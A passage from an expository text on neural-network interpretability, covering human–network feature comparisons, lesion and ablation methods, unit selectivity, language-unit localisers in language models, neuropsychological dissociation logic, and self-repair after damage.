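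The comparison uses different methods for people and networks. Players select what they expect to help a partner, which may differ from what they use themselves, and a gradient doesn't show what would happen if a whole ear disappeared. Part of the decline in agreement could therefore come from changes in the networks' gradients. Fel and colleagues ran a second experiment that treats people and networks more alike. They revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in each Clicktionary photograph, and 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether it showed an animal. The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose with the number of pixels shown. BagNet33 was the most similar to people, and the more accurate networks were again less similar. The experiment still depends on how networks handle masked pictures, so it can't show by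 itself that they use whole photographs differently from people.

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to agree with people, using a method they call the neural harmonizer. During ordinary training on photographs, it adds a penalty for differences between the network's gradient map and the ClickMe map. The penalty compares the maps at several levels of blur and counts only the regions that are more important than average. For a transformer called ViT, agreement on new photographs rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy rose by 4%.

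Higher agreement on ClickMe is weak evidence that the network now works more like a person, because the training rewarded that agreement. The harmonised ViT also became more like people in the animal experiment, which is stronger evidence because that experiment was not part of its training. The gain in accuracy shows that high accuracy and agreement with people can go together. Fel and colleagues think the usual decline in agreement as accuracy rises may come partly from networks relying on accidental regularities in ImageNet.

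### Decision variables in monkeys and networks

Qian and colleagues compare observers by estimating each one's decision variable, without making maps of the image. For the linear observer, this variable is the total *s*. Two observers with the same accuracy can rank the images very differently. For example, one may easily recognise a boat that the other almost mistakes for a car.

The researchers used recordings of 100 neurons in each of two monkeys that had looked at 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, they found the weights on the neurons that best separated the two. The weighted sum gave each image a total for each monkey, and they correlated the two monkeys' totals across images of the same category. Mixing the categories would have made any two accurate observers seem similar, because both would give boats high totals and cars low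 ones. They repeated the procedure with the activations in each network's next-to-last layer. To correct for noise, they divided the neurons or units into two halves and used the same square-root rule as in the formula for the ceiling.

The decision variable correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a monkey and a network, across 43 networks trained on ImageNet. The monkey-network correlation fell as the networks' ImageNet accuracy rose (correlation −0.70). Training on larger collections of images did not raise it, and those networks averaged 0.24.

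The figure of 0.57 comes from a single pair of monkeys, so it is an uncertain ceiling. The monkeys were only looking at the images, and the researchers chose the weights that turned neural activity into decisions. But the decline with accuracy doesn't depend on the ceiling, and it matches the ClickMe result despite differences in species, images and measure. Together, the two studies are good evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy has not made networks more like primates in how they classify images. Many of the 43 networks are variants of the same few designs, so the trend is less certain than it would be with 43 unrelated designs.

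Earlier studies using Cohen's kappa found that networks trained on larger datasets agreed better with people. Qian and colleagues think this may be because those networks were more accurate on the unusual test images. That would have brought their accuracy closer to people's and so raised the maximum possible kappa.

### When maps match and mechanisms differ

Two observers can use the same features but combine them differently. The car networks described earlier have RISE maps with the same pattern, although one network needs either wheel and the other needs both. *Different computations over the same inputs produce selective behavior* examines this problem in the brain with the rules AND, OR and XOR (one or the other, but not both). All three rules depend on the same two inputs, so knowing which inputs matter doesn't reveal the rule.

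The difficulty remains when comparing activity inside the observers. Grujičić argues that representational similarity analysis, which checks whether a brain and a network treat the same images as alike, can measure similarity in several ways. Different measures match different mechanisms in the brain and the network, and the method provides no way to choose between the measures.

Observers that apply the same rule can also produce different maps. A person sees fine detail only near the point of gaze, while a network receives the whole picture at one resolution. If both apply the same template to what reaches them, the person's map will still have less fine detail away from that point. To check whether this explains the difference, researchers can blur the network's pictures to match human vision, as Muratore and colleagues did for rats.

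Daube and colleagues defend comparing features as a necessary first step. They follow the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a system from the steps that achieve it and from the hardware that carries out those steps. They argue that if a person recognises a horse by its shape and a network recognises it by a watermark, comparing when and where each processes the picture would be pointless, because they are processing different things. The example of the wheels doesn't refute this argument, which doesn't depend on shared features proving a shared mechanism.

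Song and colleagues consider the representation of gender in their maps to be largely independent of whether a brain or a network carries it out, and suggest that engineers could copy such representations from people into machines. Copying them might be enough for ordinary photographs. If a person and a network both rely on the eyes and mouth, changing those features should affect both of them. But if one needs both features and the other needs only one, a surgical mask will stop the first from recognising the face but not the second.

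## Disabling units and measuring the loss

A RISE map can show that a network relies on a car's wheels. An experimenter can find out which units the network needs by disabling some of them and measuring how much worse it does on the same images.

### The procedure

The experimenter first chooses which parts to disable. In a convolutional network, this is usually a channel, meaning one filter and its whole activation map, because a filter disabled at one position would still work at all the others. Many papers call a channel a unit. In a transformer, the part may be an attention head, one of several sets of attention weights that operate in parallel in a layer.

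An experimenter can also remove a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across several units. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1, and the direction to remove is the one in which both rise together. The activity along that direction is 2 and 2, and subtracting it leaves 1 and −1. The difference between the two activations is still 2, but their average is now 0.

The next choice is the value that replaces the normal activity. Fixing the activation itself is safer than setting the unit's incoming weights to zero, because a unit without incoming weights may still output a constant. The constant can come from a bias, which is a fixed number added to the unit's summed input, or from batch normalisation, which rescales each channel and then shifts it by a learned amount.

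The experimenter then tests the damaged network on several tasks, because a lesion that ruins dog recognition may ruin everything else as well. In that case, the disabled units have no special connection with dogs.

Finally, the experimenter disables random sets of the same number of units and repeats the tests for each set. If the originally selected units matter no more than others, their lesion is as likely as any of the random ones to do the most harm. With three random lesions for comparison, it has a one in four chance of doing the most harm, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 random lesions.

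Two lesions of equal size may differ in strength. If the chosen units have an average activity of 50 and the random units an average of 1, setting the chosen units to zero removes far more activity from the network. The chosen units may also lie mostly in one critical layer. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) deals with the second problem by spreading each lesion across layers and components in proportion to their size. A random control can also match the chosen units in number per layer and in average activity.

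### Zero, the mean or a value from another image

Suppose a unit's activity ranges from 4 to 6 with a mean of 5, and its output weight is 2, so it adds between 8 and 12 to a total in the next layer. The experimenter can replace its activity with zero, with its mean, or with its value for another random image (resampled replacement). The typical change in the table is the square root of the average squared change, assuming every activity between 4 and 6 is equally likely.

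| Replacement | Change in the next layer's total | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 to 12 | 10.1 |
| Mean | 0 to 2 | 1.2 |
| Value from another image | 0 to 4 | 1.6 |

Zeroing a unit measures the effect of removing its whole contribution. Most of the effect here comes from losing a constant 10, which the unit adds for every image and which a bias could supply instead. Replacing the activity with its mean keeps that constant, so it measures only the loss of the information the activity carries about the image.

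The difference can be large in later layers. If the next unit subtracts 7 from this total and applies ReLU, it normally outputs between 1 and 5. With the first unit fixed at its mean, the next unit outputs 3 for every image. With the first unit set to zero, the next unit's total is −7, so it outputs zero. The experimenter has then disabled both units and may attribute the second unit's contribution to the first.

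Replacing a unit's output with its mean can also give the unit a value that it never produces. A unit that outputs either 0 or 10, equally often, has a mean of 5. Resampling avoids this problem by using the unit's output on another image, but it can introduce false evidence. If the input is a photograph of a cat and a dog detector's replacement value comes from a photograph of a dog, the network receives false evidence for "dog". The experimenter has to repeat the measurement with many other images, and the choice of images affects which information is removed. Drawing replacements only from images of the same class as the input keeps information about the class and removes the rest.

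When several units are disabled together, taking all their replacement values from the same image preserves naturally occurring combinations of activity, while taking each unit's value from a different image removes those combinations too.

Setting units to their mean output can do more damage than setting them to zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods by disabling more and more channels in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The mean did much more damage, so they used zero in all their experiments. One likely reason is that many units output 0 for most images. If a unit outputs 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, setting it to zero changes its output for only one image, while setting it to its mean of 1 changes its output for all ten, nine of them slightly. With hundreds of channels set to their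 means, the network receives weak evidence for many features that are not in the image.

A finding is more trustworthy if it holds for several replacement values, as with the fill for a masked image. If zeroing a unit greatly harms performance but fixing it at its mean does no harm, the network depends on the unit's constant output but not on its information about the image.

### Early experiments on selective units

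Between 2018 and 2020, researchers lesioned image classifiers, small by present standards, to test whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers ask the same question about every new kind of network.

Morcos and colleagues first tested how well whole networks withstand damage by disabling units one after another in random order and plotting the accuracy. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Memorising separate answers probably uses more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a random lesion is more likely to hit something the network needs.

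The same pattern held among networks trained with correct labels. Of 200 networks of one design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood lesions better than the five that did worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, resistance to lesions correlated with accuracy on new images (correlation 0.914). Morcos and colleagues suggest that lesions could help to choose between networks when few labelled images can be spared for testing.

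Training can also make a network more resistant to lesions. Dropout, a common training technique, disables a random share of the units at each step. Networks trained with dropout to memorise shuffled labels withstood lesions up to about the share of units disabled in training, but their performance collapsed quickly beyond it. They may have kept only as many copies of each piece of information as they needed to withstand dropout.

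To measure how selective a unit is, Morcos and colleagues compared its average activation for its favourite class, *a*, with its average for all other classes, *b*:

selectivity = (a − b) ÷ (a + b)

A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

In a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST digits, a unit's selectivity correlated at only 0.095 with the harm done by disabling it. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels mattered less. Depth probably explains part of this correlation. Selectivity rises from layer to layer, and lesions in early layers do more harm, so pooling the layers produces a negative correlation even if selectivity makes no difference within any of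 them. When layers were considered separately, the later ones showed no relationship, and most of the negative correlation came from the early ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as stripes or wheels.

### Losses confined to a few classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that most of a lesion's effect is not visible in overall accuracy. They disabled single channels in AlexNet after training it to recognise 365 kinds of place. When they disabled a channel that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Disabling a channel that responded to waterfalls reduced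 accuracy on photographs of waterfalls by 50 points.

The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over all the classes. Losing 23 points on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a channel's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it was a good predictor of the largest loss on any single class.

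The largest of 365 losses will be well above zero even if a lesion has no special effect on any class. Suppose disabling a channel makes the network wrong on about 10 more of a class's 200 test photographs and right on about 10 others, all by chance. The net change for a class will typically be 4 or 5 photographs, or just over 2 percentage points, but the worst class out of 365 will lose 6 or 7 points. A largest loss of 5 points is therefore no evidence of specialisation. Chance can't explain the losses for waterfalls or youth hostels, which are much larger and fall on the classes one would expect from the channel's response.

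More than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer caused a loss of over 10 points on some class when disabled. Zhou and colleagues also disabled several channels in turn, each time choosing the one that did most harm to a given class. The average loss on that class was about 28 points after five lesions and more than 40 after ten, while the same number of random lesions made almost no difference. This comparison favours the chosen channels if the same images are used to choose them and to measure the harm, so the choice and the test need separate data, as they do for the brightest spot on a map.

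### Why a selective response does not show need

A unit's selectivity describes what makes it respond, and disabling the unit shows what depends on that response. Suppose a network answers "dog" if a total exceeds 8, and two units each add 10 to the total for dogs and nothing for other images. Both have a selectivity of 1. If either one is disabled, a dog still produces a total of 10 and a correct answer, so neither unit is necessary on its own. A third unit that responded to dogs in the same way but had an output weight of zero would also have a selectivity of 1, but it would have no effect on the total.

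Unselective units can matter a great deal. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to read MNIST digits. It had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and reached 94.6% accuracy. They then disabled the units in the first hidden layer one at a time.

| Disabled unit | Loss of overall accuracy (percentage points) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
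| 12 | 44.5 | Losses of more than 80 points on 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Accuracy on 5 rose by 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 | Loss mostly on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Unit 19 is the easiest to describe, because the network seems to depend on it mainly for one digit. Unit 12 has no such simple description, but disabling it does almost four times as much damage. Disabling a unit can also improve performance on a class, as disabling unit 3 did for the digit 5. If unit 3's output counts as evidence against 5, disabling it will correct the classification of some 5s that the network previously misclassified.

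*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of such methods in both fields, raised the question of what predicts a unit's importance if its selectivity doesn't. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a channel's weights predicted both overall losses and losses on single classes. Meyes and colleagues repeated their lesions in 20 more networks and found that units tended to matter more if the distribution of their incoming weights had changed more during training. Experimenters can calculate both measures from the weights without running the network, but neither measure shows what a unit's function is.

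### Disabling two units together

Meyes and colleagues also disabled units in pairs, looking for digits that the network could read after either single lesion but not after both. More than half of the 6s fell into this group when units 12 and 19 were disabled. Improvements can also exceed the sum of the single-lesion effects. Disabling units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, compared with a total of 3.59 for the two single lesions.

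Meyes and colleagues conclude that the network stores some features redundantly. If two units can stand in for each other, only the double lesion does harm. If the network needs both units, the double lesion does no more harm than either single lesion, and so less than the sum of the two. Meyes and colleagues give detailed results for a few striking pairs, so their experiment is good evidence that strong redundancy exists in such a network, but not that double lesions generally do more harm than the sum of the single ones.

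Testing every pair is practical only in small networks. A layer of 20 units has 190 pairs, while a language model with 131,072 units has about 8.6 billion. Researchers can instead disable random combinations and estimate each unit's Shapley value, its average contribution over many combinations.

Redundancy also helps a network recover if training continues. In VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers, Meyes and colleagues disabled a quarter of the filters in one of the two layers where lesions did most harm. They then kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained the rest. After one pass through the training images, top-five accuracy (how often the correct class was among the network's top five answers) was within one percentage point of its original value. They repeated the lesions and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were disabled, and accuracy still recovered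 to within four points. The loss measured straight after a lesion therefore shows what the trained network depended on, which may be far more than the task requires. Even without retraining, later layers sometimes compensate for part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

### Changing selectivity during training

Lesions of a trained network cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the training instead. Training normally minimises a measure of the network's errors. They added a term for selectivity:

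quantity to minimise = error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The size of α sets how much selectivity counts relative to errors.

Leavitt and Morcos cut average selectivity in a ResNet20 network trained on CIFAR-10 to two-fifths of its usual level without reducing accuracy. Cutting it to about a twentieth lowered accuracy by roughly 2%. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

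One objection is that the networks might have kept the same selectivity but spread it across combinations of units. Two units that each respond equally to cats and dogs can still differ in a way that separates cats from dogs, so a combination of them can be as selective as a single unit was before. Leavitt and Morcos searched for such combinations and found that they had also become less selective.

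These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. Lesioning the bed channel shows that one trained network relies on it to recognise bedrooms. Leavitt and Morcos show that training can produce an accurate network with hardly any class-selective channels. We need lesions to explain a particular network and training experiments to learn what image recognition requires in general.

Selectivity may also matter in ways that final accuracy doesn't reveal. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were harder to fool with deliberately altered images but coped less well with natural disturbances. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), researchers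 confirmed the earlier result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they disabled many units together. Redundancy would explain the difference, because disabling one selective unit has little effect if another unit duplicates it.

### Face units and object units

An experimenter can also choose units by how much disabling them impairs performance, rather than by how they respond. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained a VGG-16 network on two tasks at once, identifying 1,714 people by their faces and classifying objects into 423 categories. They ranked the filters in a layer by how much disabling them impaired each task, then disabled the top 20% for one task or the other. Lesions in the last convolutional layer produced a double dissociation, in which disabling the face filters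 mainly impaired face recognition and disabling the object filters mainly impaired object recognition.

The network's design did not reserve any filters for faces. The two tasks shared every layer except the last, so the separation came from training. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees. Dobs and colleagues conjecture that the face areas of the human brain may arise in a similar way, because separate systems are a good way for one brain to do both tasks well.

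Ranking filters by how much disabling them harms performance guarantees some difference between the tasks, at least on the images used for the ranking, so the result is informative only on new images. A clean split is also more likely when the network has learned only two tasks with separate sets of answers. A network with hundreds of overlapping tasks may not divide in the same way.

### Language units found with a brain localiser

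Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain with a localiser, a short experiment that compares brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the same experiment on language models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, and recorded every unit's activity at the end of each block, one of a transformer's repeated stages. They tested whether each unit was more active for sentences than for invented words, and selected the units with the strongest difference.

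One of their examples is an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 blocks of 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in all, so the top 1% is about 1,300 units. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of units in five models and prompted them with "The quick brown fox", the models produced nonsense. When they instead disabled the same number of random units, four of the five continued with the usual "jumps over the lazy dog" and the fifth with "jumped over the lazy lamb".

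They measured the effect in ten models on three sets of language tests, such as choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Disabling just 0.125% of the units, about 160 in the Llama example, lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.1 for random units. They ran only three random lesions per model, too few to prove much for a single model. But if the language lesion did more harm than any of the three random ones in all ten models, the chance of that happening by luck would be about one in a million.

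The remaining doubt is that units that respond more to sentences may also be more active in general. Disabling them would then disturb the models more than disabling random units, whatever their function. Random units matched for average activity would be a better control, and so would replacing each unit's activity with its mean. Performance fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than on two tests of inference between sentences, which favours the original interpretation. However, a general disturbance could also produce this difference if some tests are more fragile than others.

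Later studies look for finer divisions within language. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identifies key neurons for different parts of speech in a Llama-3 model. Disabling the verb neurons changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For adjectives, the figures were 59.2% and 4.1%. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) located the units most responsive to 67 features of English grammar in seven models, and found that the models' grammatical performance depends on these units.

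AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with other abilities. They looked for units involved in demanding mental work by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and units involved in theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Disabling the top 1% of these units produced the expected losses in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for theory of mind.

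People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other minds. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a language model without its language units, by contrast, fails every test because it cannot understand any question put to it in words. Researchers therefore can't tell from such a lesion whether the model's ability to do arithmetic has survived, whichever localiser they use.

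### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, could in principle be given questions that need less language. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) extended the search for mathematical and theory-of-mind units to five vision-language models and eleven language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They set the activity of 1% of the units to zero and gave the models multiple-choice questions. The vision-language models answered mathematical questions about images from the MathVista and MMStar collections.

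Jamaa and colleagues disabled the units most active in the localiser, the least active units or random units, with 15 random draws per model. Disabling the most active units did not do significantly more harm than the other lesions in any of the six tests. In MATH, a collection of written problems, disabling the least active units did the most harm. When they swapped the localisers, disabling the mathematics units did more harm than disabling the theory-of-mind units in all three tests of theory of mind.

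A localiser always selects a top 1% of units, just as reverse correlation always produces an image. The theory-of-mind localiser compares only ten stories with ten others. Even if none of a model's 131,072 units responded to the difference in meaning, the localiser would still select about 1,300 of them because of accidental differences between the stories. Jamaa and colleagues recommend using larger and more varied sets of material, and keeping only units that several different comparisons select.

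Disabling the least active units may also do harm for another reason. The outputs of units at the end of a transformer block don't pass through ReLU, so they can be negative. If "least active" means the lowest value, it may include a unit at −20, and setting that unit to zero changes the model more than setting a unit at 3 to zero. Disabling such units is therefore a poor control.

The evidence from the vision-language models is even weaker. With only five models, a moderate difference between lesions could easily fail to reach significance. The image questions were also asked in words, so these tests separate language from mathematics no better than the written tests do. A cleaner experiment would disable a model's language units and ask it to match or sort pictures, using the same short instruction for every task so that any loss of language affects all the tasks equally.

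## Inferring function from damage

If disabling some units ruins a network's recognition of dogs, the network depends on those units, at least with its present weights. Determining what the units do requires a further inference. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, have argued since the 1950s about how to make that inference, and most of the errors they found can also occur in studies of networks.

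### When one ability survives

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. In an example the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed in 1955, damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, asks whether this ability depends only on the temporal lobes, and separately whether the temporal lobes serve only this ability. The sparing of touch seems to show that they do serve only this ability, but the visual task may simply be more vulnerable to any loss of capacity.

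Karl Lashley had found this kind of vulnerability in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, anywhere, seriously disrupted a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while destroying up to 50% left the habit intact for a simpler maze. A rat that has lost 30% of its cortex will therefore fail the complex maze but run the simpler one, even though no part of the cortex is reserved for complex mazes.

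The same objection applies to a patient known as LW, who could read aloud 48% of highly concrete words but only 8% of abstract ones. According to *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?*, healthy people who heard definitions could name 77% of concrete words, such as "barrel", and 23% of abstract words, such as "betray". General trouble finding words could therefore explain LW's reading pattern, without a separate store for abstract words.

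Experimenters can test this objection in a network by disabling larger and larger random sets of units and plotting accuracy on both tasks. If random damage that lowers accuracy by 10 points on one task usually lowers it by 40 on the other, a targeted lesion with the same two losses is no evidence that the targeted units are special.

### The opposite pattern

Teuber's answer was to look for a double dissociation. If damage somewhere else impairs touch and spares sight, the visual task can't simply be the more vulnerable one. In a well-known pair of reading cases, patient KT could read every regular word and every invented word, but only 47% of irregular words, which don't follow the usual rules of pronunciation. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes the usual conclusion that one system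 applies rules for turning letters into sounds and another stores whole words.

Opposite patterns of impairment can still come from a single system if two tasks use it in different ways. In this invented example, both tasks depend on one resource, and two patients have lost different amounts of it.

| Share of the resource left | Task 1 correct | Task 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (healthy person) | 100% | 100% |
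| 60% (patient A) | 90% | 60% |
| 30% (patient B) | 20% | 40% |

Two patients can show what looks like a double dissociation when one merely has milder damage than the other. For example, patient A may do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B the reverse, while A does better than B on both. To rule out milder damage as the explanation, A must do better than B on one task and B must do better than A on the other. A single resource cannot produce that result, as long as having less of it never improves performance.

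Teuber thought "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation. Davies argues that a double dissociation has never been proof, and that it supports separate systems only when they are the best available explanation. The inference also depends on assumptions, including that damage removes components without adding new ones and that everyone has the same components before an injury. A network with frozen weights satisfies the first assumption by design. The second is doubtful, because networks that start from different random weights may divide up the work differently. An experimenter should therefore make both lesions in the same network, restoring it in between, which is impossible with a patient.

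### A network that produced a double dissociation

Two patients with a reading disorder seemed to show that separate systems handle concrete and abstract words. Patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Each did better than the other on one kind of word, so different amounts of damage to a single resource cannot explain the results.

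Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced the same pattern by damaging a network that has no separate component for concrete or abstract words. The network pronounces words by way of their meanings. Its 32 letter units connect through ten hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning, and these connect through another hidden layer to 61 units for speech sounds. Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and push an approximate meaning towards the nearest one the network has learned. The network learned 40 words, and the concrete ones had more features than the abstract ones.

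Removing connections between the letters and the hidden layer mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete words. The network uses both sets of connections for every word. Concrete words have more features, which the clean-up units can use to recover the meaning when the initial pattern is inaccurate. Abstract words have fewer, so they depend more on getting the right features directly from the letters.

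Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is about the word "module". The two sets of connections do contribute differently to abstract and concrete words, and some people would call that modularity. Bullinaria suggests that researchers avoid the word. This reply does not refute Plaut's main point, which is that someone who saw only the two deficits would probably have wrongly inferred a separate store for each kind of word.

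Another reply is that many dissociations in early network models happened because the networks were too small. In a small network, one connection can contribute more to an output than the total from all the connections, because some of the others are negative. Removing that connection can reverse the output, so random damage may impair almost any set of items. Bullinaria found many such connections in a network with 30 hidden units and very few in one with 100. In large networks, the apparent double dissociations disappeared, and items that followed a rule survived damage better than exceptions. Bullinaria estimates that a model may need tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

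Even a large network can produce a double dissociation if the experimenter confuses how common the items are with how regular they are. Networks learn common items more securely than rare ones, and regular items more securely than irregular ones. Bullinaria showed that general damage to a network without modules can cause a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. Common English words are often irregular, so this confusion can easily arise in studies of language.

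Selecting striking cases can also make tasks look separate when they are not. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that apparent double dissociations in their network are just the two tails of a bell curve. For example, if 1,000 random lesions harm two tasks equally on average, the difference between the two losses might be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. By chance, about 23 lesions would then harm the first task at least 20 points more than the second, and about 23 would do the opposite. Showing only one lesion from each group would make the tasks look separate. Plaut also found that lesions of equal size in the same network had a range of effects, and warned against relying on single patients.

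*Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* describes thirty patients with damage to the same bundle of fibres in the left side of the brain. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words correlated at 0.73, so the two abilities mostly declined together. But one patient named 95% of pictures and repeated only 60% of words, while another named 28% of pictures and repeated every word. Taken alone, these two patients would form a textbook double dissociation.

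Some neuropsychologists replied that damage is still informative about systems without clear modules. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) defended this view with network models of spelling. The cases of the reading patients also support it. Bullinaria damaged networks that had learned to turn letters into sounds by a single route. The networks lost irregular words first, as KT had, but never reproduced WB's loss of invented words, so WB is evidence against a model with only that route. Chater similarly treats single dissociations as a test of particular models, but rejects double dissociation as a general rule for discovering the structure of the mind. This position also seems the most useful for research on networks, because a specific model predicts which lesions should do harm and how much.

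### Effects far from the damage

Damage to one part of the brain can stop an undamaged part from working normally. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this effect diaschisis in 1914. After a stroke on one side of the brain, for example, activity often drops in the opposite half of the cerebellum. A patient's deficit may then come partly from the cerebellum, even though a scan shows no damage there.

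James Sprague reported in 1966 that cats stopped responding to objects on one side of space after losing the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain. Removing a deeper structure, on the side that still had its cortex, restored some of the response. The first operation had evidently suppressed some of the machinery for responding without destroying it. An experimenter who stopped after the first one would have overestimated the cortex's role.

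The psychologist Richard Gregory gave a similar warning in 1961. Removing any of several resistors may make a radio howl, but that does not mean the resistors' function is to prevent howling. The howl comes from the remaining circuit, which now operates under conditions its designers never intended. Similarly, if disabling a channel makes a network label every photograph "crossword puzzle", we should not conclude that the channel's function is to suppress that label.

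The network equivalent of diaschisis occurs when a lesion pushes a later unit outside its normal range, as setting a unit to zero can do. To check for this, the experimenter can disable the first unit again while holding the later one at the activity it had in the intact network. If performance returns, the lesion did harm by disturbing the later unit. The first unit may still matter, because it may normally supply the later one with information. To test this, the experimenter can instead hold the later unit at its mean activity. If that also restores performance, the task needs the later unit to be at a normal level of activity but doesn't need information from the first unit to pass through it.

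### Recovery and self-repair

Patients often improve after an injury, so the deficits that a clinician measures months later reflect recovery as well as damage. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph studied this in a network that reads single words. At first, damage produced only a small difference in performance between kinds of word. Retraining the network turned this into a strong dissociation, like the one in patients who struggle mainly with uncommon irregular words. Part of a patient's pattern of deficits may therefore come from what the brain relearned most easily.

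People can also find another way to do a task after an injury. Davies points out that the workaround may use only components that were there before, so it need not contradict the assumption that damage adds nothing. Some language models do something comparable. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layers one at a time and found that later layers often changed their output in ways that partly compensated for the loss. The weights stayed fixed, so the ability to compensate was already in the trained network. The effect also occurred in models trained without dropout, so training with missing units cannot be the only cause.

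Self-repair makes a layer look less important than it was in the intact network. If a layer adds 2.0 to the score of the correct word, and a later layer adds an extra 1.4 when the first one is missing, the measured loss is only 0.6. To find the full contribution, the experimenter can record the later layers' outputs in the intact network and hold them at those values during the lesion. The loss is then 2.0. The experimenter can use the smaller figure to predict how the damaged model will behave and the larger one to describe what the layer contributed before the lesion.

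Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in models of several families and sizes when they disabled single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between texts, sometimes overshooting. Part of the repair came from a step near the end of the model that rescales the total activity to a standard size. Removing one head can shrink the total, so the step magnifies what is left. In some cases this restored up to 30% of the lost contribution, although no other part had taken over the head's work. A small loss after a lesion is therefore not enough to show that the model has a backup.

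### Damage to neighbouring regions

Strokes follow the arteries, so they tend to destroy neighbouring regions together. This produces misleading results in the analyses that Mah and colleagues criticised, which take each place in the brain separately and compare patients with and without damage there. In a small example, regions A, B and C lie side by side, and an ability requires both A and C but not B. Of 100 patients, 30 have damage to A and B, 30 to B and C, and 40 elsewhere.

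| Region | Impaired among patients with damage there | Impaired among the other patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 |
| B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| C | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 |

The analysis picks out B, the only region of the three that the ability does not need. Studying 10,000 patients with the same pattern of damage would only make this wrong result look more certain. Mah and colleagues recommend analysing the whole pattern of damage at once, but no analysis of these 100 patients could show that B is unnecessary, because none of them has damage to B alone.

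In a network, the experimenter can disable B alone, which removes the problem. The problem returns when researchers disable whole layers or heads, because the units in each are always disabled together. It can also return when they choose units with a localiser. A set of 1,300 units that respond to sentences may contain 100 that matter for grammar and 1,200 that are merely active at the same time, and disabling the whole set won't distinguish the two groups. Disabling random halves of the set and comparing the losses would begin to separate them.

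### Lesions in a microprocessor

The chip that Jonas and Kording damaged has 3,510 transistors. They simulated it from a complete wiring diagram, which other engineers had made from microscope photographs of the chip. They treated the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of an animal. They left out a fourth game, *Asteroids*, because it did not reliably produce a picture.

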